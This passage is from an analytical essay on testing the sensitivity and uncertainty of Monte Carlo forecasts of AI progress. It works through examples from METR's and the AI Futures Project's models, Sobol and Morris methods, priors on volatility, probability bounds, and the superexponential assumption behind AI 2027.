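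According to METR, changing only the input for how much easier the doublings get can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But its effect depends on the other inputs. Switching to a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date to 2034, but he notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that also using the recent doubling time of about four months would bring it back to 2030.

An input can also affect the forecast indirectly, in ways its role in the model doesn't suggest. Kwa noticed that making the doublings less easy lengthened the period between automated coding and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, although the input is supposed to affect only the period before automated coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, suspected this happened because the period started later, when computing power grows more slowly. He tested this by using a longer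 current doubling time instead to delay automated coding to about the same date. The period to superintelligence was again four years and two months. Comparing runs that reach an intermediate milestone at about the same date is an easy way to find out how an input produces its effect.

Kwa's smaller model for METR has 8 inputs instead of 33. Its sensitivity test fixes one input at a series of values and draws all the others at random each time, so the result doesn't depend on a single baseline. Two inputs delay the automation of AI research most: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much more efficient software must become to raise automation from 50% to 73% of tasks. METR draws the required efficiency gain from a range of about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, and the median date stays before 2036 unless the gain is above 37-fold. The relative importance of human labour and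 computing power matters surprisingly little, because both grow quickly in this model.

### Slopes in the small simulation

In the small simulation it is easy to change a width without moving the centre. With a gap of 10 OOM, a drift of 0.5 and a volatility of 0.5, the share above the threshold in year 15 is Φ(z), where z = −1.29. The rate at which this share changes with volatility is

slope = −zφ(z)/σ

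where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. This gives 1.29 × 0.173/0.5 = 0.45, so adding 0.1 to the volatility should add about 4.5 points to the share. The exact increase is 4.3 points. Other inputs have slopes of their own, and they aren't always such good guides.

| Change | Effect predicted from the slope (points) | Actual effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility from 0.5 to 0.6 | +4.5 | +4.3 |
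| Drift from 0.5 to 0.6 | +13.4 | +20.4 |
| Gap from 10 to 9 OOM | +9.0 | +12.1 |
| Rate uncertainty from 0 to 0.1 | 0 | +5.5 |

The slope for rate uncertainty is zero because the share depends on the square of that uncertainty, which hardly changes near zero. A modeller who left rate uncertainty out, then tested a tiny amount of it, would conclude it doesn't matter. Testing the widths against the median date can also hide their effect, because neither of them changes the share above the threshold in year 20.

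When comparing inputs, one should multiply each slope by a plausible error in that input rather than use the same step for all. With eight years of data, the standard error is about 0.13 OOM for volatility and 0.18 for drift. Multiplying these by the slopes gives errors of 6 and 24 points in the share. The 24-point figure is too crude, since raising drift by 0.18 adds 44 points and lowering it by the same amount removes 9.5, but drift is clearly the bigger problem.

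The formula also limits how far a change in spread can move the share. If the outcome has a normal distribution and its median stays fixed, raising its standard deviation by 10% moves the share by at most about 2.4 points, and doubling it moves the share by at most about 16. If someone doubles a spread and the share jumps by 30 points, the median has probably moved as well.

Random noise can hide a small effect. With 10,000 runs at each setting, the measured difference in the share between volatilities of 0.5 and 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. If the modeller uses the same random numbers for both settings, much of the noise cancels and the standard error falls to 0.20. Separate draws would need about five times as many runs to reach the same precision.

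### What one-at-a-time tests miss

In the table above, raising the volatility from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 4.3 points when the growth rate is certain. With a rate uncertainty of 0.2, it adds only 1.3 points, because most of the spread already comes from the rate. Statisticians call this an interaction. A test that changes one input at a time from a single baseline can't detect it.

Interactions also make it hard to divide a change among its causes. Suppose a modeller revises the volatility from 0.5 to 1.0 and the rate uncertainty from 0 to 0.2, which raises the share from 9.8% to 30.5%. The volatility accounts for 16 of the 21 percentage points if it changes first, but only 6 if it changes second. Both answers are correct, and averaging over the two orders gives 11.

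The AI Futures Project's new model put superhuman coding five years later than its old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to smaller effects from automating research, and about one year each to updated inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. This breakdown is more useful than the total alone, but the numbers could have been different if the group had made the changes in another order.

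Accounting for interactions requires varying the inputs across their whole ranges. AI forecasters do this less often than one might expect. Epoch AI, for example, analyzed which inputs matter in Tom Davidson's takeoff model, but describes that analysis as superficial.

### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed a method in 1991 that still changes one input at a time, but from many different starting points. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the quantity it calculates, the elementary effect of input i:

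EE_i = [f(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_k)]/Δ

Here f is the model's output, x₁ to x_k are its inputs, and Δ is the size of the step. The procedure is:

1. Choose a plausible range for every input, and rescale each range to run from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a random starting point and calculate the output.
3. Move one input by Δ, calculate the output again and record the elementary effect.
4. From the new point, move the next input, and continue until every input has moved once.
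5. Repeat from perhaps 20 other starting points, then take the mean and the standard deviation of each input's effects.

An input with a large mean effect is important. A large standard deviation in an input's effects indicates that the effect depends on the values of the other inputs or on the input's own value.

To study guessed variances, the modeller should vary the settings, such as volatility and rate uncertainty, and measure how the outcome share changes. Published analyses more often measure how the arrival date depends on the drawn values. This shows whether fast algorithmic progress brings the date forward, but not whether a wider distribution for algorithmic progress would change the share.

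For a small example, take the effect on the year-15 share of raising volatility from 0.5 to 0.6, from three starting points:

| Drift | Rate uncertainty | Effect on the share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −1.7 |

The effect is negative in the last row because a drift of 0.7 puts the median run past the threshold by year 15. The mean effect is 1.3 points and the standard deviation is 3.0, so the mean alone would make volatility look unimportant. Many analysts therefore average the absolute values, which gives 2.4 points.

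Morris screening needs few evaluations. With k inputs and 20 starting points, it takes 20(k + 1), or 680 for a model with 33 inputs. The AI Futures Project's developers said a run of their model took about a second, so screening its arrival date would take about 11 minutes. If the output is a share, each evaluation is a whole Monte Carlo simulation, so screening takes thousands of times longer unless a formula for the share is available.

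### Sobol indices

The indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. METR's test is close to the idea. It plots the typical date for each value of one input, with everything else random. If that curve is steep, learning the input's true value would tell you a lot about the date. The first-order index makes this precise:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i])/Var(Y)

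E[Y | X_i] is the average output when input i has a given value. S_i is the proportion of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of input i.

The total-order index for input i is the proportion of variance that would remain if someone knew the value of every other input. It includes input i's interactions with the other inputs, so the gap between the total-order and first-order indices measures how much of input i's influence depends on them.

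Both come from comparing pairs of runs:

1. Draw a full set of inputs, run the model, and repeat N times.
2. For each run, make a partner that keeps input i and redraws everything else. The correlation between the outputs of the paired runs estimates the first-order index.
3. Make another partner that redraws only input i and keeps everything else. Half the average squared difference between the outputs, divided by the variance, estimates the total-order index.
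4. Do the same for every other input.

An efficient design reuses runs between inputs and needs N(k + 2) runs for k inputs. With 33 inputs and N = 10,000, that is 350,000 runs, or about four days of computing if each run takes a second. In a model with yearly shocks, one can treat all the shocks in a run as a single input, since there is no need for a separate index for each year's shock.

The small simulation doesn't need to be run for this. By year 15, shocks with a volatility of 0.5 add 3.75 to the variance of X, the gain in effective compute in OOM. The uncertain growth rate adds 225s², where s is the rate uncertainty. The table gives first-order indices for two guesses of s, for X and for the yes-or-no outcome of being above the threshold.

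| Output in year 15 | Rate uncertainty | Due to the rate | Due to the shocks | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in OOM | 0.1 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Gain in OOM | 0.2 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Above the threshold or not | 0.1 | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Above the threshold or not | 0.2 | 47% | 17% | 36% |

The rate and the shocks add in X, so they don't interact there. But crossing the threshold usually takes both a fast rate and favorable shocks, and much of the variance in that outcome comes from their interaction. A Sobol analysis of log effective compute or of the arrival date can therefore mislead us about which inputs drive the share.

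### The ranking inherits the guesses

A more serious problem is that when the rate uncertainty is unknown, the table's ranking depends on the modeller's guess at it. The main source of doubt appears to be shocks if the guess is 0.1 and the growth rate if it is 0.2, and the available data allow both guesses. The indices describe the uncertainty that the modeller put in, so an input with too narrow a range will rank low however little anyone knows about it.

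The Direct Approach would have the same difficulty. In a forecast seven years ahead, its interval for the compute requirement is more than eight times as wide, in orders of magnitude, as its original interval for spending growth. Variance scales with the square of the width, so the requirement would have more than sixty times the influence. That largely reflects how unsure Epoch's staff were in an internal poll. When Hadshar swapped inputs, spending growth had the largest effect of those she changed, because the forecasters disagreed with Epoch by far more than Epoch's own range allowed.

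Screening has the same weakness, since someone has to choose the ranges in step 1. I'd still use both methods, but repeat them with low and high guesses for the doubtful widths. An input that ranks near the top every time deserves more research. If the order keeps changing, as it does here, the widths themselves need study, for instance with a two-level simulation that also draws the widths at random.

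The ranking also depends on the horizon, since an uncertain rate matters more in longer forecasts. Improving a five-year forecast therefore calls for different data than improving a thirty-year one.

### Test new distributions without new runs

Trying many combinations of widths can be slow if each one needs a new simulation. In 1987, Richard Beckman and Michael McKay described a way to reuse existing runs. Lemaître and colleagues applied the same idea in 2015 to test how an estimated probability of failure responds to changes in the input distributions.

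The method gives each run a weight:

weight = (probability density of its inputs under the new distribution)/(density under the old one)

The new share is the total weight of the runs in which the event happens, divided by the total weight of all runs. Suppose the existing runs have a rate uncertainty of 0.2 and the modeller wants to try 0.1. A run with the average growth rate, 0.5, gets a weight of 2, one with a rate of 0.7 gets 0.45, and one with 0.9 gets 0.005. Fast and slow runs now count for less, and the share in year 15 falls from 24% to about 15%, the same as a new simulation would give.

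The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

Reweighting the runs to change a single normal input's standard deviation by a factor k leaves an effective sample k√(2 − k²) times the size of the original. Starting from a standard deviation of 0.2, narrowing to 0.1 keeps 66% of the sample, widening to 0.25 keeps 83%, and widening to 0.28 keeps only 28%. Beyond 0.283, the variance of the weights is infinite. The calculation will still produce a share, which may look reasonable until a rare extreme run changes it. It is therefore better to simulate with wide distributions and narrow them afterwards.

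Changing several inputs at once is harder because the weights multiply. Raising the volatility from 0.5 to 0.6 keeps 90% of the sample for one shock, but only 0.9¹⁵, or about 20%, for all fifteen shocks in a fifteen-year run. Raising it to 0.65 keeps less than 1% for all fifteen. In this model, only the sum of the shocks determines whether a run is above the threshold in year 15, so the modeller can weight the sum as a single normal input and keep 90% at a volatility of 0.6. That doesn't work for the share of runs that have crossed the threshold at some point, because that share depends on the order of the shocks.

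Weighting also can't show what would happen beyond a model's hard limit on an input, because there are no runs there to weight. Davidson and Houlden's model sets such a limit on the returns to research.

The AI Futures Project has used reweighting on its own forecasts. In August 2026, Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving automated coding a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. According to the AI Futures Project, he then reweighted the runs to match his own distribution and used them to get a new forecast for more advanced AI. If he had matched only those two dates, the weights would be 0.86 for runs in which automated coding arrives before 2030, 1 for those between 2030 and 2035, and 2 for later ones. These weights are mild enough that the effective sample size would be about 90% of the original.

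The method was harder to apply in a later case. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's runs that matched METR's evidence of a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is the same as using weights of 1 and 0. Among these runs, the median date for an AI that can replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large by then, so a batch of 10,000 would leave fewer than 400. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May left even fewer runs and gave slower predictions. The remaining runs all come from the tails of the input distributions. The group had set many of those distributions by guessing a median and an 80% or 90% interval, which gives little information about the tails.

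### Test whether inputs move together

Every method so far can go wrong if the inputs are related. PMI's *Decision analysis in projects*, a guide for project managers, warns that a simulation has to include the relationship between any two related variables, or the analysis will be wrong. METR's smaller model nevertheless draws its basic inputs independently, and the standard Sobol indices also assume independence.

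Suppose training compute has yearly shocks of 0.3 OOM and algorithms have shocks of 0.4. If ρ is the correlation between them, the volatility of effective compute is

σ = √(0.3² + 0.4² + 2ρ × 0.3 × 0.4)

| Correlation | Volatility (OOM) | Share above in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 17% |

The share more than quadruples between the top and bottom rows, although neither width has changed. To simulate this, the modeller draws two independent standard normal numbers each year and mixes them:

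```
z1 = normal(0, 1)
z2 = normal(0, 1)
compute_shock = 0.3 * z1
algo_shock = 0.4 * (rho * z1 + sqrt(1 - rho^2) * z2)
```

Shocks to compute growth and algorithmic progress seem more likely to be positively than negatively correlated, since a chip shortage would slow both. A one-at-a-time test that lowers compute growth but holds algorithmic progress fixed may therefore describe a quite unlikely future.

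Errors in the rates for compute and algorithms could be negatively correlated, because estimates like the one from Whitfill and colleagues have offsetting errors. The modeller therefore needs separate correlations for the shocks and for the rates. Suppose the rate uncertainty is 0.12 OOM for compute and 0.16 for algorithms, which combine to 0.2 if they are independent. With the yearly shocks above and no correlations, the share in year 15 is 24%. A correlation of 0.8 for both the shocks and the rates raises it to 30%. With 0.8 for the shocks and −0.5 for the rates, it is 23%, almost the same as with no correlations.

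## Treat the variance itself as unknown

Even a careful estimate of volatility from eight years of data can be wrong by a factor of two. A modeller who enters only the best estimate gets a single outcome share that doesn't reflect this uncertainty. Two-level simulation includes the uncertainty by also drawing the variance inputs at random.

### An outer loop around the simulation

The outer loop draws a value for each variance input, such as volatility. The inner loop holds those values fixed, simulates thousands of futures and counts how many are above the threshold. Each pass through the outer loop produces its own outcome share, so the modeller ends up with a list of shares. For the running example, in which effective compute has to grow by 10 OOM at a drift of 0.5 OOM a year, the pseudocode is:

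```
repeat 1000 times:                    # outer loop
    volatility = draw_volatility()
    above = 0
    repeat 10000 times:               # inner loop
        x = 0
        for year = 1 to 15:
            x = x + normal(0.5, volatility)
        if x >= 10: above = above + 1
    save above / 10000
```

In the simplest version, `draw_volatility` picks 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 with equal probability.

| Volatility (OOM) | Above in year 10 | Above in year 15 | Above in year 25 |
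|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.06% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 9.8% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 5.7% | 26% | 69% |
| **Average** | **1.9%** | **12%** | **84%** |

In year 25 the three shares span 30 points, so volatility still matters. Comparing only the average with the share at a volatility of 0.5 would hide this, because the two are equal.

Oracle's *Generating 2D Simulation Results*, part of a spreadsheet tool's manual, works through an example with 100 outer trials and 1,000 inner trials. It shows the results in a table with one row per outer trial and in a chart that overlays the curves from different trials. With 1,000 inner trials, an estimated share of 10% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is small compared with a range of 26 points.

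A modeller who wants only the average can use a single loop that draws a new volatility for every run. This estimates the same average more precisely than two loops do. With 100,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.1 points, compared with 1.1 for 100 outer trials of 1,000 inner trials each, because the two-loop version tries only 100 volatilities. The second loop is useful only for showing how much the result varies with volatility.

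The range also depends on what the modeller puts in the outer loop. *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 1997) separates variability (real differences, such as those between people's body weights) from uncertainty (lack of knowledge). Two-level simulations usually put uncertainty in the outer loop and variability in the inner one. That works well for a population exposed to a chemical, but a compute forecast is about a single future, so a growth rate that holds for a whole run could go in either loop.

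Suppose volatility is 0.5 and rate uncertainty is 0.2. With the growth rate in the inner loop, the simulation gives a single share of 24% in year 15. Moving the growth rate to the outer loop gives a range of shares, the middle 80% of which run from 0.05% to 76%, although their average is still 24%. If the yearly shocks moved to the outer loop too, every share would be 0% or 100%. A reported range of shares is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which inputs varied between them. From here on, only the variance inputs vary between shares.

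### The case for a single averaged probability

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before looking at the data. Multiplying the prior for each value by the probability of the data under that value gives the posterior, which supplies the weights for averaging the shares. The formula that turned a short record into a Student t distribution computes this kind of average exactly.

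The best argument for averaging is that people have to act. A company deciding whether to build a data centre has to act as if the probability were above or below some level, and for that it needs a single probability rather than a list of three shares. If it thinks the three volatilities are equally likely, it should use 12% for a bet about year 15.

The usual reply is that the prior is another guess. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses priors proportional to

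1/σᵏ

where σ is the unknown standard deviation and k measures the strength of prior knowledge. A larger k puts less weight on large values. Weitzman's reason for this form is that a prior meant to express ignorance shouldn't depend on the units of measurement, and only priors of this form meet that condition.

The next table applies three of these priors to the running example, assuming that the modeller knows the drift and that yearly changes typically differ from it by 0.5 OOM.

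| Prior | Share above in year 15, after 3 yearly changes | After 8 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (flat) | 20% | 13% |
| k = 1 | 14% | 12% |
| k = 3 | 8% | 9% |

The choice of prior changes the share by a factor of 2.6 with three years of data and hardly matters for most purposes with eight. But most AI forecasts have less than eight years of comparable data, and results under the same priors would differ more for year 10 than for year 15.

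### Averaging makes the tails heavier

In the first table, 0.08% of runs are above the threshold in year 10 when the volatility is 0.5. The average over all three volatilities is 1.9%, about 25 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the runs with a volatility of 1.0. If the modeller gave that volatility a weight of one tenth instead of one third, the average would fall to about 0.6%. The probability of a very early date therefore depends mostly on the weight given to the largest volatilities, and a calm record contains little information about them.

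The three volatilities have an average variance of 0.43, equivalent to a volatility of 0.66. A single normal distribution with that volatility puts 0.8% of runs above the threshold in year 10, compared with 1.9% when averaging over the three volatilities. In year 15 it puts 16% above the threshold, compared with 12%. The results differ because averaging over an unknown variance moves probability to the centre and the far tails from the regions between them.

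Weitzman based an argument about climate policy on these heavier tails. If the standard deviation of economic growth is unknown, averaging over it turns a normal distribution into a Student t. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the harm from losing a little more consumption rises exponentially. Because the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite for any finite amount of data, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

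A modeller can remove the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, as he did himself, in one illustration at 1% of today's level. He argued that the answer then depends on the floor, which nobody knows how to set. A prior that gives very little weight to large standard deviations also makes the answer finite, but the answer is then just as sensitive to the prior.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution is important but argued that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), explains that the theorem needs both heavy tails and harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000,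 and real societies don't behave like that. The theorem also contains no policies, and Nordhaus notes that a terrible tail needn't affect the best policy if no policy can prevent the worst outcomes. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

In a test from Nordhaus's draft, a planner who writes building rules for earthquakes with a 1% yearly chance repeats the analysis for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, to see whether the rules stop changing. Compute forecasters can similarly raise the largest volatility that their prior allows and see whether the forecast stops changing.

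With no data, a prior with k = 1 and volatilities from 0.25 to 1 gives an average share of 11% in year 15. Raising the upper limit to 2 gives 18%, and raising it to 4 gives 24%. The share approaches 50% as the limit rises, so without data it mostly reflects the choice of limit. With eight yearly changes as data, the limit barely affects the share, which is 11.3% with a limit of 1 and 11.6% with no limit.

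If the logarithm of effective compute follows a Student t distribution, mean effective compute is infinite, like Weitzman's expected value, however long the record is. Limiting the volatility makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary limit. Outcome shares don't have this problem because they can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who is unsure of the volatility should report medians and shares, and leave out "expected compute".

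### The case for bounds

Some statisticians and philosophers would rather not average at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes theories that represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. An event's lower and upper bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that any distribution in the set gives it, here 0.06% and 26% for year 15.

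Supporters of this approach object to false precision. Someone who has no idea whether the volatility is 0.2 or 1.0 has no evidence for giving each the same weight, and 12% looks like the result of a measurement. A classic example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities makes both choices reasonable for someone who maximises expected winnings. They make more sense if red has a probability of one third and blue has one anywhere from zero to two thirds. (Another explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn.)

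Engineers use a similar idea called a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution the modeller considers possible. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes several ways to make one, including varying the parameters of a normal distribution within intervals. Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) used p-boxes in an engineering exercise, representing random variation with probabilities and most of what they didn't know with intervals.

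In the running example, the box for year 15 encloses all normal distributions with a median of 7.5 OOM and a volatility between 0.2 and 1.0. Its two curves meet at 7.5 OOM because every distribution in the set has half its runs below that level. At 10 OOM the curves are far apart, and the share of runs above that level could be anywhere from 0.06% to 26%. No prior is necessary, but someone still has to choose the volatility limits of 0.2 and 1.0.

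Bounds widen quickly as the modeller adds uncertain inputs. If the drift could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the share in year 15 could be anywhere from almost zero to 40%. The bounds for different years also come from different volatilities. The upper bound for year 15 is the share at a volatility of 1.0, while the upper bound for year 25, 99%, is the share at 0.2, so a reader who combines them gets a forecast that no single volatility produces.

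Bounds can also lead to poor decisions. Suppose a forecaster accepts only bets that look good at every volatility in the set. One bet wins $90 if effective compute is above the threshold in year 15 and loses $10 if it isn't, which is bad if the probability is less than 10%. Another loses $88 if effective compute is above the threshold and wins $12 if it isn't, which is bad if the probability is more than 12%. The forecaster turns down both, although together they win $2 whatever happens. Defenders of bounds can reply that the forecaster should judge the bets together, but the two aren't always available at the same time.

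Robust Bayes methods, as Ferson and colleagues call them, are a reasonable compromise. The modeller updates several plausible priors on the data and reports the range of results. For the priors in the table above, that range is 8% to 20% after three yearly changes and 9% to 13% after eight. It narrows as evidence comes in, unlike the fixed interval from 0.2 to 1.0.

### When averages and medians disagree

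Anyone who reports a list of shares as one number also has to choose how to summarize them. For the three shares in year 15, the mean is 12% and the median is 9.8%. The geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters use to combine opinions, gives 2.8%. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability.

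The gap grows when a model multiplies uncertain inputs, as a health economist who writes as Froolow showed in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Froolow used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step given the ones before. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds across these results gave a risk of 1.6%.

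A smaller example from the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* shows why. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Their median is 0.99%, but their mean is 3.2%. One low factor makes a product small, and other factors can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Readers quickly objected to the 1.6%. For independent inputs, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so uncertainty by itself doesn't lower the average risk. Froolow checked this and found that the simulated risks had a mean of 9.65%, while multiplying the arithmetic means for each step gave 9.74%. The original 18.7% was higher because it used the geometric mean of the odds for each step, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from switching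 between kinds of average.

The choice of average matters when placing a bet. If a probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking, because the overall chance of winning is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, and someone who relied on that would turn the bet down. Froolow agreed that the mean suits cases like this, but argued that any single summary loses information that matters.

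Another objection was that a few extreme answers had a large effect. Dropping the most extreme 10% of answers to each question raised the estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. Drawing each step from a different person also assumes that the answers are independent, but someone optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the rest. Froolow described the method as "incredibly brittle" to such correlations. Several readers also thought that a model in which everything has to go wrong makes the risk look too low.

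Froolow's better argument is about what to do with the distribution. Suppose the houses in a neighbourhood have an average fire risk of 10% a year, but the risk is 50% if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. Expensive insurance would suit a house with a 10% risk, but no house has that risk. An owner should find out who did the wiring, and rewire only if it was that electrician. In the same way, Froolow recommends separate plans for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and more research into which one we live in. This works only if research can resolve the uncertainty. A survey respondent who answers 50% could mean that the outcome depends on facts we could discover, or that it is a matter of chance. As one reader pointed out, Froolow's method treats the two identically.

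### Find where the decision changes

In robust decision making, an approach associated with RAND, the analyst starts with the decision to be made, runs the model for many combinations of inputs, and looks for those at which the preferred action changes. People who can't agree on a value for the volatility may still agree on whether it is above or below the level at which the preferred action changes.

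Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent a loss of $10 billion if effective compute is above the threshold in year 15. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of being above the threshold is more than 10%. With a known growth rate, the probability passes 10% at a volatility of 0.50 OOMs a year. (The cutoff is about 0.47 if what matters is whether effective compute has crossed the threshold at any time by year 15.) The government therefore only has to decide whether the volatility is more than about half an OOM a year.

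| Volatility (OOM) | Cost of preparing | Expected loss without preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1 billion | $0.006 billion |
| 0.5 | $1 billion | $0.98 billion |
| 1.0 | $1 billion | $2.6 billion |

With equal weights, the expected loss without preparing is $1.2 billion, so a Bayesian would prepare. The bounds on the probability lie on both sides of 10%, so they don't settle whether to prepare. Analysts who don't want to use a prior often compare regrets, meaning how much worse each action is than the best one for a given input. The largest regret from preparing is almost $1 billion, wasted if volatility is 0.2, while not preparing costs up to an extra $1.6 billion, if volatility is 1.0. Preparing therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, but not preparing would if volatilities above 0.75 were ruled out.

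The table also shows how much research is worth. If the government could learn the true volatility before deciding, it would prepare only if it were 1.0, and its average cost would fall from $1 billion to $0.66 billion. It should therefore pay up to about $340 million to learn the volatility exactly. An imperfect estimate is worth less, and waiting eight years for better data would use up half the time.

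Adding the uncertain growth rate changes the picture. The share is above 10% whenever

15σ² + 225s² > 3.8

where s is the rate uncertainty. If s is 0.1, preparing is worthwhile at any volatility above 0.32. If s is more than 0.13, it is worthwhile at every volatility, including zero. Eight years of data left a standard error of 0.18 for the drift, so on that evidence the argument about volatility no longer affects the decision. With s at 0.2, volatilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 give shares of 21%, 24% and 30%.

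The decision could still change if the central estimate of the drift is wrong. With a volatility of 0.5 and a rate uncertainty of 0.2, preparing is not worthwhile if the drift is below 0.36. The government would do better to spend its research money on estimating the drift. If a model has no formula, the analyst can find the same kind of boundary by running the model on a few thousand combinations of inputs and marking those where preparing is the better choice.

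### What to publish

EPA wrote its principles for studies of pollution, but most of them apply to any Monte Carlo forecast. A report should give enough detail for others to reproduce the result, explain the choice of each distribution, and discuss correlations between inputs. It should also show whether the tails of the output remain stable when the simulation uses more runs or different random numbers. EPA asks analysts to be very explicit about expert judgement, because readers may otherwise trust a guess as much as hard data.

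Wide inputs aren't always the cautious choice, as the small simulation showed. Forecasters should therefore be more careful with EPA's advice that, when data are limited, they use the widest family of distributions consistent with what they know. It is better to publish results for both narrow and wide inputs.

A summary for the running example fits in a small table:

| Item | What the forecaster reports |
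|---|---|
| Drift | 0.5 OOM a year, chosen for illustration |
| Volatility | 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, equally likely; a guess |
| Rate uncertainty | 0 in the main version, 0.2 in the alternative; both guesses |
| Correlations | Yearly shocks independent of each other and of the growth rate |
| Share above in year 15 | 0.06% to 26%, average 12% |
| The same, with rate uncertainty of 0.2 | 21% to 30%, average 25% |
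| Share above in year 25 | 69% to 99%, average 84% |
| Where the share in year 15 passes 10% | Volatility of 0.50, or any volatility if rate uncertainty exceeds 0.13 |
| Code | Link to the exact version, with input files and random seeds |

The list should include the code even when the written description looks complete, because small mismatches like those in Epoch AI's appendix for the Direct Approach can stop a reader from reproducing the results.

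## Test the form of the model

Sensitivity tests and two-level simulations vary a model's numbers but keep its equations. In the running example, effective compute has to grow by 10 OOM, and its drift is a constant 0.5 OOM a year. If the drift instead halves after year 8, the median run gains 8 × 0.5 + 17 × 0.25 = 8.25 OOM by year 25, rather than 12.5. With a volatility of 0.5, the share of runs above the 10-OOM threshold in year 25 is Φ((8.25 − 10)/2.5), or 24%, instead of 84%.

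Widening the inputs to the constant-drift model could not have brought the share of runs past the threshold in year 25 down to 24%. The median run is past the threshold by then, so extra volatility or rate uncertainty pulls the share down towards 50% but never below it. In year 15, wider inputs move the share in the opposite direction from the slowdown. Doubling the volatility raises it from 9.8% to 26%, while the slowdown lowers it to 1.4%. The first eight years of data can't show which model is right, because the two are identical until the slowdown begins.

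### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* shows how much one structural assumption can affect a forecast. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in *Timelines Forecast* when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

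The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon. It starts in March 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and a 45% chance to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the remaining 10% of runs, each doubling takes 10% longer.

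On the superexponential branch the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by 0.9 moves every term one place along, so S − 0.9S leaves only the first term and the new last one, 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Dividing by 0.1 gives S, and the time for n doublings is

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

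As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting level and the threshold determine n, but neither affects the 45-month limit.

| Starting time horizon | Time horizon required | Exponential (months) | Superexponential (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 month | 42 | 28 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
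| 15 minutes | 1,200 years | 104 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

(The table counts working time, at 2,000 hours a year, and leaves out the model's adjustments for cost and for AI speeding up research.)

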